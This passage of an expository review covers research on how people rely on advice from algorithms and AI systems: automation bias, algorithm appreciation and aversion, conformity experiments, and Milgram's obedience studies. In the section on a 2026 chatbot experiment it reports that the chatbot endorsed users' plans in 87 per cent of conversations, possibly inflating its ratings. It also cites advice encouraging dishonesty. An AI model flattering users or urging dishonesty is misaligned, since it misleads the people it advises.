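The experts probably used the AI. Their average error fell to 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it, and they became more confident. But the experiment cannot show how much of the 7 per cent or the 0.44 was due to the AI rather than ordinary variation between readings. It also cannot show the effect of order, because all the experts worked alone first and saw the AI's estimate alongside the image in the second round.

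### How much of the conflict order explains

Order explains part of the conflict between the two fields. People who must give their own answer first are generally less likely to follow a wrong recommendation from an AI system. In the radiology experiment, though, the effect was only a few percentage points, far too small to turn general overreliance into general neglect of advice. The effect was reversed when people received good advice about a stranger's age. Those who saw the advice first ended up further from it than those who answered first.

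Both kinds of error also occur whether the advice comes before or after a person's own answer. Agudo and colleagues review an experiment on the carbohydrate content of meals, in which people who answered first followed fewer wrong AI recommendations than people who saw the recommendation first, but both groups followed some. The radiologists who saw the AI output from the start still did worse than they would have by copying it.

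People are more likely to keep their first answer after seeing advice if they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 people, in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of switching would have about a 37 per cent chance if they were one point more confident. This is a correlation from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that having unsure people answer first may do little to stop them switching.

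Most current experiments on AI advice require people to give their own answer before they see the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which gave people advice from several AIs, also used this order. These experiments may underestimate how often people follow a wrong recommendation in a system like RisCanvi, where the machine's assessment comes first and the official never has to record an independent one.

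The rest of the conflict arises because researchers count different things. The student who blindly accepts the aid's answer on 14 per cent of slides misuses the aid by one measure and neglects it by another, and changing when the aid's answer appears would not reconcile the two measures.

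## Whether the source is a machine or a person

Automation researchers also tend to study machines, such as the aids in flight simulators, whereas the advisors in most judge-advisor experiments are other people. If people trusted machines more than other people, that could explain why pilots follow their aids too readily and judges follow their advisors too reluctantly.

Whether people treat advice differently because it comes from a machine is hard to test in everyday life, because machines and people rarely give the same advice. A driver who follows the satnav over a passenger may have learned that the satnav's directions are more accurate. Researchers therefore give everyone identical advice and randomly label it "algorithm" or "person", so any reliable difference between the groups comes from what they take the label to mean. The choice of human label matters as much as the choice of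 machine label, since advice from a crowd, a stranger and an expert deserves different weights.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues used this design for several tasks, starting with estimating the stranger's weight from a photograph. The table gives the average weight of advice under each label.

| Task | People | Human source | Weight, human | Weight, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
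| Stranger's weight | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' chart positions | 215 | Average of 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people in another study | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Stranger's weight, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The algorithm label increased the weight people gave the advice by between 0.12 and 0.16 in each experiment. In the first experiment, it also made people more confident. Those who saw the algorithm label put the chance that their estimate was within ten pounds at 71 per cent before the advice and 80 per cent after it. With the human label, the figure rose from 71 to 75 per cent.

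The third task was meant to be unfavourable to algorithms. Participants read a description of a man or woman and predicted how attractive and funny that person would find a possible date, and how much they would enjoy dinner together. Participants still gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the human advice. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict this result, and on average they expected the human advice to get more weight, by 0.14.

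In the repeated weight experiment, a third group of 52 people chose their advisor before seeing any advice, and 39 chose the algorithm. The alternative was a single participant, so this is weak evidence of whether people would choose an algorithm over a specialist.

### Against oneself, and among professionals

The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. In another experiment, 403 people had to estimate where a US state ranked for departing airline passengers. Before seeing any data on the state, they chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when it was their own.

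Participants' confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, at 3.8 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, but they rated their confidence in themselves at 2.9 and in the other participant at 2.5. The algorithm's advantage was smaller when the alternative was their own judgment because they had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger, not because they had less confidence in the algorithm.

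A last experiment compared 301 online participants with 70 professionals in US national security, who made forecasts more often in their work. Both groups estimated the stranger's weight and the probabilities that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. As before, the online participants relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people, but the professionals relied little on either.

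Logg and colleagues report that this made the professionals less accurate than the online participants when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. That finding depends on only three events. The advice was good on Tesla and slightly better than chance on Britain, but it put the chance of the sanctions at 12 per cent, and they happened. The two groups also differed in more than expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for instance), so the experiment is weak evidence that expertise itself makes people ignore algorithms.

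### After people see the algorithm err

None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) examined what people do after seeing one err. In the first study, 361 people and a statistical model used the same details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, their own results, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

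People who had seen the model's results chose it less often. The same happened in the other three studies that varied what people saw, although the model was always more accurate. Human forecasters made 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model in predicting students' success, and 90 to 97 per cent more in ranking states by airline passengers.

Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the human. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, although in one study the difference was not statistically significant.

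In the first study, confidence in the model fell from a little over 3 to about 2.5 on a five-point scale, which was roughly level with people's confidence in themselves, which hardly changed. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so people could reject the model without thinking it was worse.

Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this can reasonably expect to stop making an error that the model will keep making. But this improvement would have affected the bonus only if it came within the next few predictions.

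### Why appreciation and aversion can both be right

The two papers seem to contradict each other, but they differ in what people compared the algorithm with, how the researchers measured reliance, and whether people had seen any errors:

| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Measure | Errors seen? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, label experiments | Other people | Weight of advice | No | More weight for the algorithm |
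| Logg and colleagues, bonus experiment | Another participant | Choice | No | 88% chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, bonus experiment | Oneself | Choice | No | 66% chose the algorithm |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, four studies | Oneself or another participant | Choice | Varied | Fewer chose the model after seeing it err |

Seeing the algorithm make errors is the difference that matters most in producing aversion. In the bonus experiment, people chose between the algorithm and themselves, and most chose the algorithm, so offering that choice is not enough to produce aversion. The experiment also used the airline task from one of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, so the task does not explain the difference either. People can also show aversion when they are not defending their own predictions, because it appeared when 354 people chose between the model and another participant.

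The other two differences affect how large the aversion looks. Dietvorst and colleagues found, as Logg and colleagues later did, that people were more willing to favor the algorithm over a stranger's judgment than over their own. Making people choose between sources also magnifies small changes in trust. A person who comes to trust an algorithm slightly less might reduce the weight they give it from 0.50 to 0.45, but if they must choose one source for ten rounds, the same change can make them drop it altogether.

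Losing confidence in a machine after an error is not always a mistake. In Manzey and colleagues' simulated life-support system, people who had seen the aid fail once were less likely to accept its later wrong diagnosis. They could keep using the aid while checking it more carefully. Dietvorst's participants had no gauges to check the model against and could not rely on it a little less, so losing confidence could only move them towards a worse forecaster.

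### Expecting machines to be nearly perfect

One belief could explain both why people initially favour algorithms and why errors put them off. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment with the camouflaged soldiers in which students learned they would have help on 200 slides. Half expected a computer program's verdicts, and half expected an earlier participant's. The researchers told both groups that their aid was imperfect, then asked how many errors it would make.

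On average, students predicted that the computer would make 14 errors and the person 46, so they expected the computer to be right about 93 per cent of the time and the person 77 per cent. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Anyone with these expectations should give the computer more weight, but will also be more disappointed when it errs as often as an ordinary forecasting model does.

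Dietvorst and colleagues found similar optimism in the larger of their two airline studies, which had 1,036 participants. People with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. People who had seen the model perform expected it to get 15 right, and people who had seen only their own results expected to get 8 right themselves.

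Both expectations fell by about half, so on this measure people were no harsher on the model than on themselves. The model's expected score dropped by more points only because it started higher. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a human's. The confidence ratings support this, since confidence in the model fell significantly and confidence in the human did not. The expected scores suggest a simpler explanation, that people start with an inflated view of the model and experience partly corrects it.

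People were right to lower their estimate, since even 15 exact answers was far too many. They lost money by backing a forecaster they themselves expected to do worse. Among those in this study who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63 per cent chose it if they had not seen it perform and 55 per cent if they had. So "aversion" can describe a group in which most people still choose the algorithm.

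### Harder tasks

If people think machines are especially good at difficult calculations, their preference for machine advice should grow as a task gets harder. Three online experiments in 2021, with about 1,500 participants in total, tested this by asking how many people were in a photograph. The advice supposedly came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct.

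In the first experiment, each participant saw only one label. The algorithm label added 0.11 to the weight participants gave the advice on easy photographs and 0.14 on hard ones. In the second, every participant saw both labels, each on different photographs, and the algorithm label had a clear advantage only on the hard ones. In all three experiments, its advantage was between 0.035 and 0.038 larger on hard photographs than on easy ones.

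Difficulty consistently increases people's reliance on an algorithm more than their reliance on a crowd, but the difference is small. In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's advice 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, and the algorithm's 0.17 more. Most of the increase was therefore unrelated to whether the advice came from a machine.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the correct number. Participants got no feedback, but they could see that the number looked wrong. The bad advice lost about 0.11 of its weight when it came from the crowd and a little over 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. The larger loss for the algorithm resembles the aversion in Dietvorst's studies, although participants here were judging a single implausible answer rather than a record of errors.

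### What larger collections of studies show

Because preferences vary with the task, an average across all tasks may not mean much. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It divides tasks by whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task, and whether they think the task requires attention to an individual's particular needs, which the paper calls personalisation.

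The paper measures preference with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For comparison, the difference of 0.15 in the weight of advice in the first experiment on the stranger's weight corresponds to a d of 0.42. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable and personalisation as unnecessary, and preferred humans (d = 0.50) in all other cases. According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting.

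The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates the four combinations. These are the figures without eight outlying results, and positive numbers mean a preference for AI:

| | Personalisation unnecessary | Personalisation necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Either drawback is enough to turn people against AI, and having both is no worse than having one. The division is also imprecise. The 80 per cent prediction interval for a new study in the favourable group runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a mild preference for humans would be unsurprising. Predicting whom a stranger would like to date seems to call for personalisation, yet Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation in that task. The classification is based on ratings of each task by coders, not by the participants whose preferences it is meant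 to explain.

Many of the studies also have little to do with advice. They cover restaurant robots, automated job interviews and news articles written by software. Preferring to be interviewed by a person rather than a program doesn't involve rejecting an estimate, so a researcher can't calculate a weight of advice from it.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a modest average preference for humans (d = −0.21). They argue that resistance to AI often results from how researchers study it, including which humans they compare it with. When the human was an expert, as in four-fifths of the results, people preferred the human by 0.27. When the human was a non-expert, the difference was 0.01, which was indistinguishable from zero. Logg and colleagues mostly compared their algorithm with ordinary participants, which made a preference for the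 algorithm more likely than if they had compared it with doctors or financial advisers.

People were also much less averse to systems with limited autonomy (−0.05) than to those with extensive autonomy (−0.28). Decision aids leave the decision to the user, so the general figure probably overstates how much people resist them.

What people think of a source can also differ from how they act on its advice. Zehnle and colleagues found a preference for humans of 0.11 in what people thought, 0.22 in what they did or would do, and 0.31 in what they felt. *AI aversion or appreciation?* likewise reports stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. Only 67 of Zehnle's 440 results measured actual behaviour, so most of this literature is about opinions of AI, whereas automation bias is about what people do with it.

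The preference for humans has weakened, from 0.42 in work published between 2015 and 2019 to 0.12 in work from 2020 onwards. The latest publications in the collection date from 2023, so even the later figure mostly predates the everyday use of capable chatbots.

### Better ratings, similar donations

A newer experiment with live conversations shows how far opinions and actions can diverge. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone.

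People rated the chatbot as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, and its advice as more convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences in donations was statistically significant.

The two kinds of advisor said different things, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of labelling an advisor as a machine or a person. The chatbot wrote 525 words per conversation and the human advisors wrote 65. The chatbot was also more likely to give facts and reasons, and it endorsed what the person was planning in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors. People may have rated it highly because it was more thorough or because it agreed with them. Only 64 per cent of those with a human advisor believed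 they were talking to a human, but the main results were the same when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who did.

The similar donations may reflect similar advice. When advisors suggested an amount, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so the two groups had little reason to donate different amounts, whatever they thought of the advisor. Averages can also hide individual changes in opposite directions. The experiment could also have missed a real effect, since its results are compatible with the chatbot having lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

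Even so, the result is a reason not to infer how much people rely on a source from how highly they rate it. A researcher with only the ratings would have predicted that people would follow the chatbot much more.

### Preferring machines without overusing them

Algorithm appreciation depends on how people rate a machine against another person, but their use of the machine depends more on how they rate it against themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues make this second comparison central to their account of automation use. Someone who rates machines above other people may therefore still use machines too little.

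In one of Dietvorst's studies, all participants saw the model's results and their own, but some could earn the bonus with predictions that were only roughly right. This group chose the model less often than participants paid under stricter or error-based rules. They were more confident in themselves, but no less confident in the model.

A further experiment by Logg and colleagues is the clearest case of people showing algorithm appreciation while still underusing the algorithm's advice. In it, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm that averaged the estimates of 314 participants. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34.

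The best weights were much further apart. For one person of similar accuracy, the best weight is 0.5. Averaging n independent estimates divides the error variance by n, so the formula J / (J + A) becomes

best weight = J / (J + J/n) = n / (n + 1)

For 314 people this is 314/315, or almost 1. (The result is the same if everyone's errors overlap equally.) Participants gave the person 0.26 less than the best weight and the algorithm 0.66 less. They showed algorithm appreciation by giving the algorithm 0.10 more weight than the person, but they should have given it about 0.5 more.

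The soldier experiments support the same conclusion. Most students staked their reward on their own answers, even after learning that the computer's were far more accurate. Some said they felt obliged to rely on themselves, for instance because a reward should reflect their own work. Students gave this reason more often when the aid was a person (24 of 55) than when it was a computer (9 of 54). So people may accept a machine's help more readily partly because, regardless of its accuracy, they don't feel they are profiting from somebody else's effort.

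Automation bias can also occur without any preference for machines. Dzindolet and colleagues distinguish it from a "bias toward automation", the expectation that machines will outperform people. They expect people to use a human aid's answers as a shortcut, just as they use a machine's. For example, a clinician who accepts wrong markings from machines and colleagues equally often would show no algorithm appreciation on a test.

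Maier and colleagues cite a possible example from outside automation research. In a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues, advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. Participants did not need to believe that a machine knew better to follow bad advice.

The two tendencies are logically independent, but high expectations of a machine could produce both. Someone who expects 14 errors in 200 answers from a machine and 46 from a person would expect to find one error in about every 14 of the machine's answers they check, and one in about every four of the person's. If they think checking is worthwhile only when it catches an error at least one time in ten, they will check the person's answers and trust the machine's. They will then show algorithm appreciation and, sooner or later, automation bias. Telling them how often the machine really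 errs might correct both.

But this can't be the whole cause of automation bias. The students in Skitka's flight simulation underestimated the monitor's reliability and still followed most of its wrong recommendations. Lowering their opinion of the monitor further might have made them check more, or they might have kept following it anyway.

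## Conformity and the discomfort of disagreeing with a machine

People may follow an answer they don't believe because disagreeing is uncomfortable. Social psychologists call this normative influence and have studied the discomfort in groups of people. If a machine can cause it too, some of what human factors researchers call automation bias may be conformity.

### Asch's lines

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked them to match a line on one card with one of three lines on another, calling out their answers in turn. All but one of the students worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The real participant sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

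The 123 participants answered wrongly on 36.8 per cent of those 12 comparisons. Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, were wrong 0.7 per cent of the time. Of the 123, 29 made no errors and 35 made eight or more.

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reports what participants said after the experiment. Some of those who went along with the group had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected that the group was copying its first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but conformed anyway. Some who resisted had come to believe the majority, but felt obliged to report what they saw. Whether people conform or resist, their public answers can therefore differ from their private beliefs.

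In one variant, 14 participants heard the group's answers but wrote down their own. Errors fell to 12.5 per cent, and nobody followed the group when it chose the line furthest from the right length. Some pressure probably remained, because 13 of the 14 assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's.

A single ally had an even larger effect. When one other person gave the right answers, participants erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group. If the ally joined the majority after six comparisons, errors rose to about the level Asch had seen without an ally, but they rose less if he left for an appointment instead.

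Errors still dropped to 9 per cent when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's. He gave participants no evidence for the correct line, but he showed that someone could contradict the group aloud. This suggests that people had been going along partly to avoid being the only one to disagree. But his answer also showed that people in the room could misjudge the lines, which would make the majority's answer less convincing as evidence.

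### Separating the two kinds of influence

Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tried to measure normative influence separately from informational influence, in which people take others' answers as evidence. They defined normative influence as conforming to the "positive expectations" of another person, a group or even oneself.

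They repeated Asch's task with 101 students at New York University. Each student judged 18 comparisons with the lines in view and 18 from memory, and the supposed other participants were wrong on 12 comparisons in each set. The table gives the average number of errors in the direction of the group, out of a possible 24.

| Situation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
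| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on unsigned paper | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on signed paper | 1.38 |

In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. The others couldn't show disapproval, so normative influence should have been weak. Deutsch and Gerard attribute most of the remaining errors to informational influence.

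The prize version used the same partitions and lights, but the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the five of 20 groups that made the fewest errors. Students made twice as many errors as they did without the prize, although it rewarded accuracy. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obliged to the other members, which nobody did without the prize. A prize might also make the others seem more careful, and their answers therefore better evidence. Deutsch and Gerard reply that the others appeared motivated and able to answer correctly in both versions. That is plausible for such an easy task, but they did not measure how careful students thought the others were.

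Anonymity reduced errors by only a sixth in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, whereas written answers reduced them by two thirds in Asch's variant. Written answers probably had the larger effect because the group never found out what the participant had written. Deutsch and Gerard's students believed that their choices lit up on the others' panels, and many didn't realise that the others could not tell whose choice it was.

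The last three rows of the table are relevant to advice research, where people also usually answer before seeing the advice. Writing an answer on paper removed about three quarters of the conformity here. Deutsch and Gerard interpret this as normative influence against conforming, since people feel they ought to stand by their own judgement. Some advice discounting may have the same cause. A written answer also stops people from misremembering what they first thought, which could explain part of the drop in conformity. The effect was far smaller among the veterinary radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing an AI system's output, perhaps because an X-ray leaves more room for doubt than a line does.

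### Whether a machine can expect anything

Deutsch and Gerard briefly considered a case in which someone compares two lines in an optical illusion and a measuring instrument that has always been right gives a different answer. The person may well change their mind. But an instrument has no expectations for the person to meet, and Deutsch and Gerard thought its effect could hardly count as normative influence "except in the most indirect sense".

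Normative influence could still operate indirectly. The people who installed the machine may expect others to follow it. Users may also treat it like a person out of habit. And because Deutsch and Gerard's definition includes expectations people have of themselves, someone who thinks a responsible worker follows the system could feel uncomfortable overruling it even when alone.

Experiments on these routes have had mixed results. *Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) reviews a 2019 experiment in which people ranked ten artworks and then discussed their ranking with an artificial agent. The agent changed their answers when it used informational tactics, but not when it used normative ones. Even people seem to exert little normative influence through a screen. Normative influence was weak in a 2019 online version of Asch's task, while informational influence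 persisted in other tasks.

In their first study, Riva and colleagues tested informational influence by showing 156 people pictures with between 138 and 288 dots, for seven seconds each. Participants then saw two estimates at once, one labelled as a human's and the other as an AI's. One was 15 per cent too high and the other 15 per cent too low, so neither was closer to the truth. Participants' answers ended up closer to the AI's estimate. In a second study, 102 people judged how well certain concepts described evocative images, and they conformed more to the human. People's expectations about which source is better at each task easily explain this difference, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to avoid disagreement.

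### Discomfort among crowd-workers

Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, argue that machines exert normative pressure. They attribute this pressure to the legitimacy algorithms have in a society or workplace, so a machine can exert it without approving or disapproving of anyone.

In four studies, 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small paid tasks online, classified simple images and received recommendations from an AI system, some of which were wrong. People could do the task perfectly without help, so it was more like Asch's line-judging task than like reading a lung scan, where a clinician may have good reason to think that the AI system detects more. Substantial percentages of the workers still followed wrong recommendations.

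*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), an earlier version with three studies and 1,085 workers, put the rate at 8.8 to 26.5 per cent of tasks. Workers also followed algorithmic recommendations more than identical ones from humans. *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2020) found that misleading AI advice was persuasive even compared with advice that seemed to come from a crowd.

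The evidence for normative pressure comes from a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one thing affects another through a third. Liel and Zalmanson measured how uncomfortable workers felt about disagreeing with the AI, and found that this discomfort partially accounted for their overreliance. Confidence in the AI's judgement and a wish to save attention, the two older explanations they discuss, could also contribute.

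Self-reported discomfort in a mediation analysis is weak evidence that discomfort makes people conform, because researchers can randomize who sees a recommendation but not who feels uncomfortable. Doubt about their own judgment may lead workers both to follow the AI and to dislike disagreeing with it. Someone who has just given in may also report discomfort as a way to explain what they did. People are also poor at reporting what makes them conform. Asch's participants felt warmly towards their ally but denied that he had made them more independent, although their errors show that he had.

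Crowd-workers also have a practical reason to avoid disagreeing with an AI. The employer who posts a task can often refuse to pay for answers that look wrong, and a worker may suspect that the employer will check answers against the AI's. Their discomfort would then be fear of the employer. Liel and Zalmanson's account can partly accommodate this objection, because it already attributes the pressure to "social or work-related structures". But an employer could exert the same pressure without an AI, by checking answers against a printed answer key.

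The comparison with human recommendations doesn't settle why workers followed the AI. Fear of losing pay would not by itself make them follow an algorithm more than a person, but it would if they thought that only the algorithm represented the employer's wishes. Algorithm appreciation is another possible explanation, because workers may have thought the AI more accurate. Being watched also doesn't always make people more likely to follow a machine, since a worker who expects an employer to see constant agreement as a lack of judgement has a reason to depart from the AI now and then.

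Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. This is consistent with normative pressure, since people may be less willing to go along with a machine to avoid a little discomfort if doing so could harm somebody. It is equally consistent with inattention, since people who click through easy images for small payments may accept whatever answer is already on the screen and look properly only once the answer seems to matter. Workers' discomfort is some evidence that inattention isn't the full explanation, because they must notice a disagreement to feel uncomfortable about it. But it doesn't show how many of the errors came from workers who noticed.

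### Groups of robots and panels of AI advisors

Asch's participants faced several people at once, a situation that a group of machines might recreate but a single machine can't. The group's identity matters even among humans. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which public conformity was 58 per cent when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8 per cent when it belonged to another. If people regard robots as outsiders, a group of robots should produce little conformity.

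*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) summarises three experiments on whether people conform to robots. Brandstetter and colleagues replaced the human group in Asch's conformity experiment with robots and found no significant conformity. Salomons and colleagues did find conformity, using a different version of the task. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to a group of robots, while adults tended to resist.

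Riva and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the task. People tend not to conform to robots or computers when the right answer is clear, and are more likely to when it is uncertain. This points to informational influence, because other opinions are most useful to someone who is unsure. It also makes Liel and Zalmanson's result more surprising, since their images had clear answers. Perhaps a recommendation that comes with a paid task has an authority that a robot in the next chair lacks. Inattention could also explain the difference, because someone who sits among robots and must answer in turn would find it hard to answer without paying attention.

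The newest work studies AI advisors instead of robots. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people judged moral dilemmas after seeing the answers of a human majority, short answers from an AI model, or the model's answers with explanations. The paper concludes that AI can sway even moral judgements, but that the mechanism appears to differ from social conformity.

*More Isn't Always Better*, by Tsuchiya and Baba, comes closer to Asch's question about allies. Online participants in Japan predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They then read predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs and answered again. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time. The table shows how often, with panels of five, people who had disagreed with the AI majority switched to its answer.

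| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four agree | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three agree | 30% | 21% | 28% |

One dissenting AI significantly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks, much as one ally reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. But a dissenting answer is also evidence about which answer is right. If the five AIs erred independently, a unanimous panel would be right 99 per cent of the time and a majority of four 93 per cent, so the fall in switching from 67 to 38 per cent looks too large for people who were only weighing evidence. The AIs had learned from the same data, though, so their errors probably overlapped and the true figures would be different. The dissenting AI also gave reasons for the participant's own answer, whereas Asch's ally only named a line.

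If social pressure caused much of the switching, participants should have noticed it, but they reported little. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the pressure they felt from the AIs between 1.1 and 1.6 on average, and the ratings were no higher for panels than for a single AI. Tsuchiya and Baba nevertheless infer a mixture of social conformity and plain vote-counting, partly because people who felt more pressure switched more often. That correlation is weak evidence, since it was significant in only one of nine combinations of task and panel size. A few participants said they felt they had to go along once the AIs formed a majority, while others said the majority seemed more likely to be right.

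In a second study, another 88 participants saw panels of three with human faces, names and a conversational tone. They did not switch more than people who saw the plain version, and on average they did not feel more pressure. If machines exert normative influence by seeming human, photographs and names are evidently not enough to produce it.

However, norms between people can persist when a machine is present. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a game in which four players, one of them labelled either "human" or "AI", decided how much to contribute to a common pot. The researchers expected the AI label to weaken the group's norms, but the group's behaviour predicted cooperation and the label did not. Players saw only combined results, so they could not tell what the supposed machine had contributed.

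### A second person at the controls

If people follow a machine because they dislike contradicting it alone, they should make fewer errors with a partner. Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students who worked alone on the simulated flight task. The pairs were no less likely to miss events that the monitor failed to announce or to follow its wrong recommendations. Across the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations, or 54 per cent.

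A second crew member should have helped even without any social pressure. If each member of a pair had independently missed 54 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and either could have stopped the response, the pair would have followed only about 29 per cent. They evidently did not check independently. People often put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task, and the co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as monitor the displays. The pilot did all the tracking and pressed all the buttons.

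This result does not establish that automation bias is different from conformity, even though an ally helped Asch's participants resist the majority and a partner did nothing for Skitka's. Asch's ally contradicted the majority aloud every time, whereas Skitka's co-pilot had no instructions to disagree and could miss the same contradiction as the pilot. A partner who says nothing is not an ally in Asch's sense, and may even make the monitor's answer look more acceptable. The result fits the view that people fail to check, because two people who don't look at the gauges have nothing to object to, but we can infer little from it about what would have happened if one of them had objected.

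The training results in the same experiment are somewhat more informative. Students who were ordered to verify every recommendation and also taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them followed 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Their omission errors did not fall. The order made no significant difference on its own, and adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation had no effect. If students had mainly felt awkward about overruling the monitor, the order alone should have helped, because it gave them explicit permission to doubt it.

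## Obedience, expert authority and handing over responsibility

In Skitka's experiment, students received orders from the experimenter and recommendations from the monitor, but only the experimenter had a recognised right to command them. Philosophers distinguish that right from superior knowledge. A sergeant is *in* authority because recruits accept the sergeant's right to give orders, while a doctor is *an* authority because patients accept that the doctor knows more about illness.

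A person's reason for following a machine affects what could stop them from following it when they shouldn't. Someone who follows it because it seems to know more should stop when better evidence contradicts it, but that evidence may not be enough for someone who thinks the rules require them to follow it.

### Milgram's variations

*Obedience to Authority* (Milgram, 1974) describes a series of experiments built on one procedure. A volunteer acted as "teacher" and gave what he believed were electric shocks to a "learner" in another room, raising the voltage by 15 volts after each mistake, up to 450. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. At 150 volts, the learner said his heart was bothering him and demanded to be let out. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on.

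Milgram then varied who gave the orders and from where. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) lists the counts for all 23 conditions he ran, including those in the third and last rows below.

| Source of the orders | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room (baseline) | 26 of 40 |
| Experimenter on the telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Ordinary man whom the absent experimenter had put in charge | 11 of 20 |
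| Ordinary man with no such appointment, experimenter absent | 4 of 20 |
| Two experimenters who disagreed | 0 of 20 |
| One experimenter, with a second experimenter as the learner | 13 of 20 |

In one of Milgram's experiments, the orders came from an ordinary man who seemed to be another volunteer and claimed to have just thought of raising the shock after each mistake. Fewer people obeyed him than obeyed the experimenter, but he had neither rank nor scientific knowledge, so we can't tell from this which of the two made people obey the experimenter. The experimenter had also left the room, and his absence alone may explain most of the drop in obedience, since almost as few people obeyed him when he gave orders by telephone.

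The other ordinary man is more informative. He knew no more about electric shocks than the teacher did, but the experimenter had given him the right to choose the levels, and 11 of 20 teachers went along with him. The difference from 4 is uncertain with groups of 20. The comparison is also an imperfect test of rank, because the teachers could still assume that the scientist who designed the experiment had made it safe.

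The number of people who obeyed fell from 26 to 9 when the experimenter gave orders by telephone instead of in the room. His superior knowledge doesn't easily explain the drop, because he knew just as much on the telephone. Several people secretly gave weaker shocks while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. They evidently didn't accept his judgement that the shocks should increase, but found it easier to lie to him than to refuse openly.

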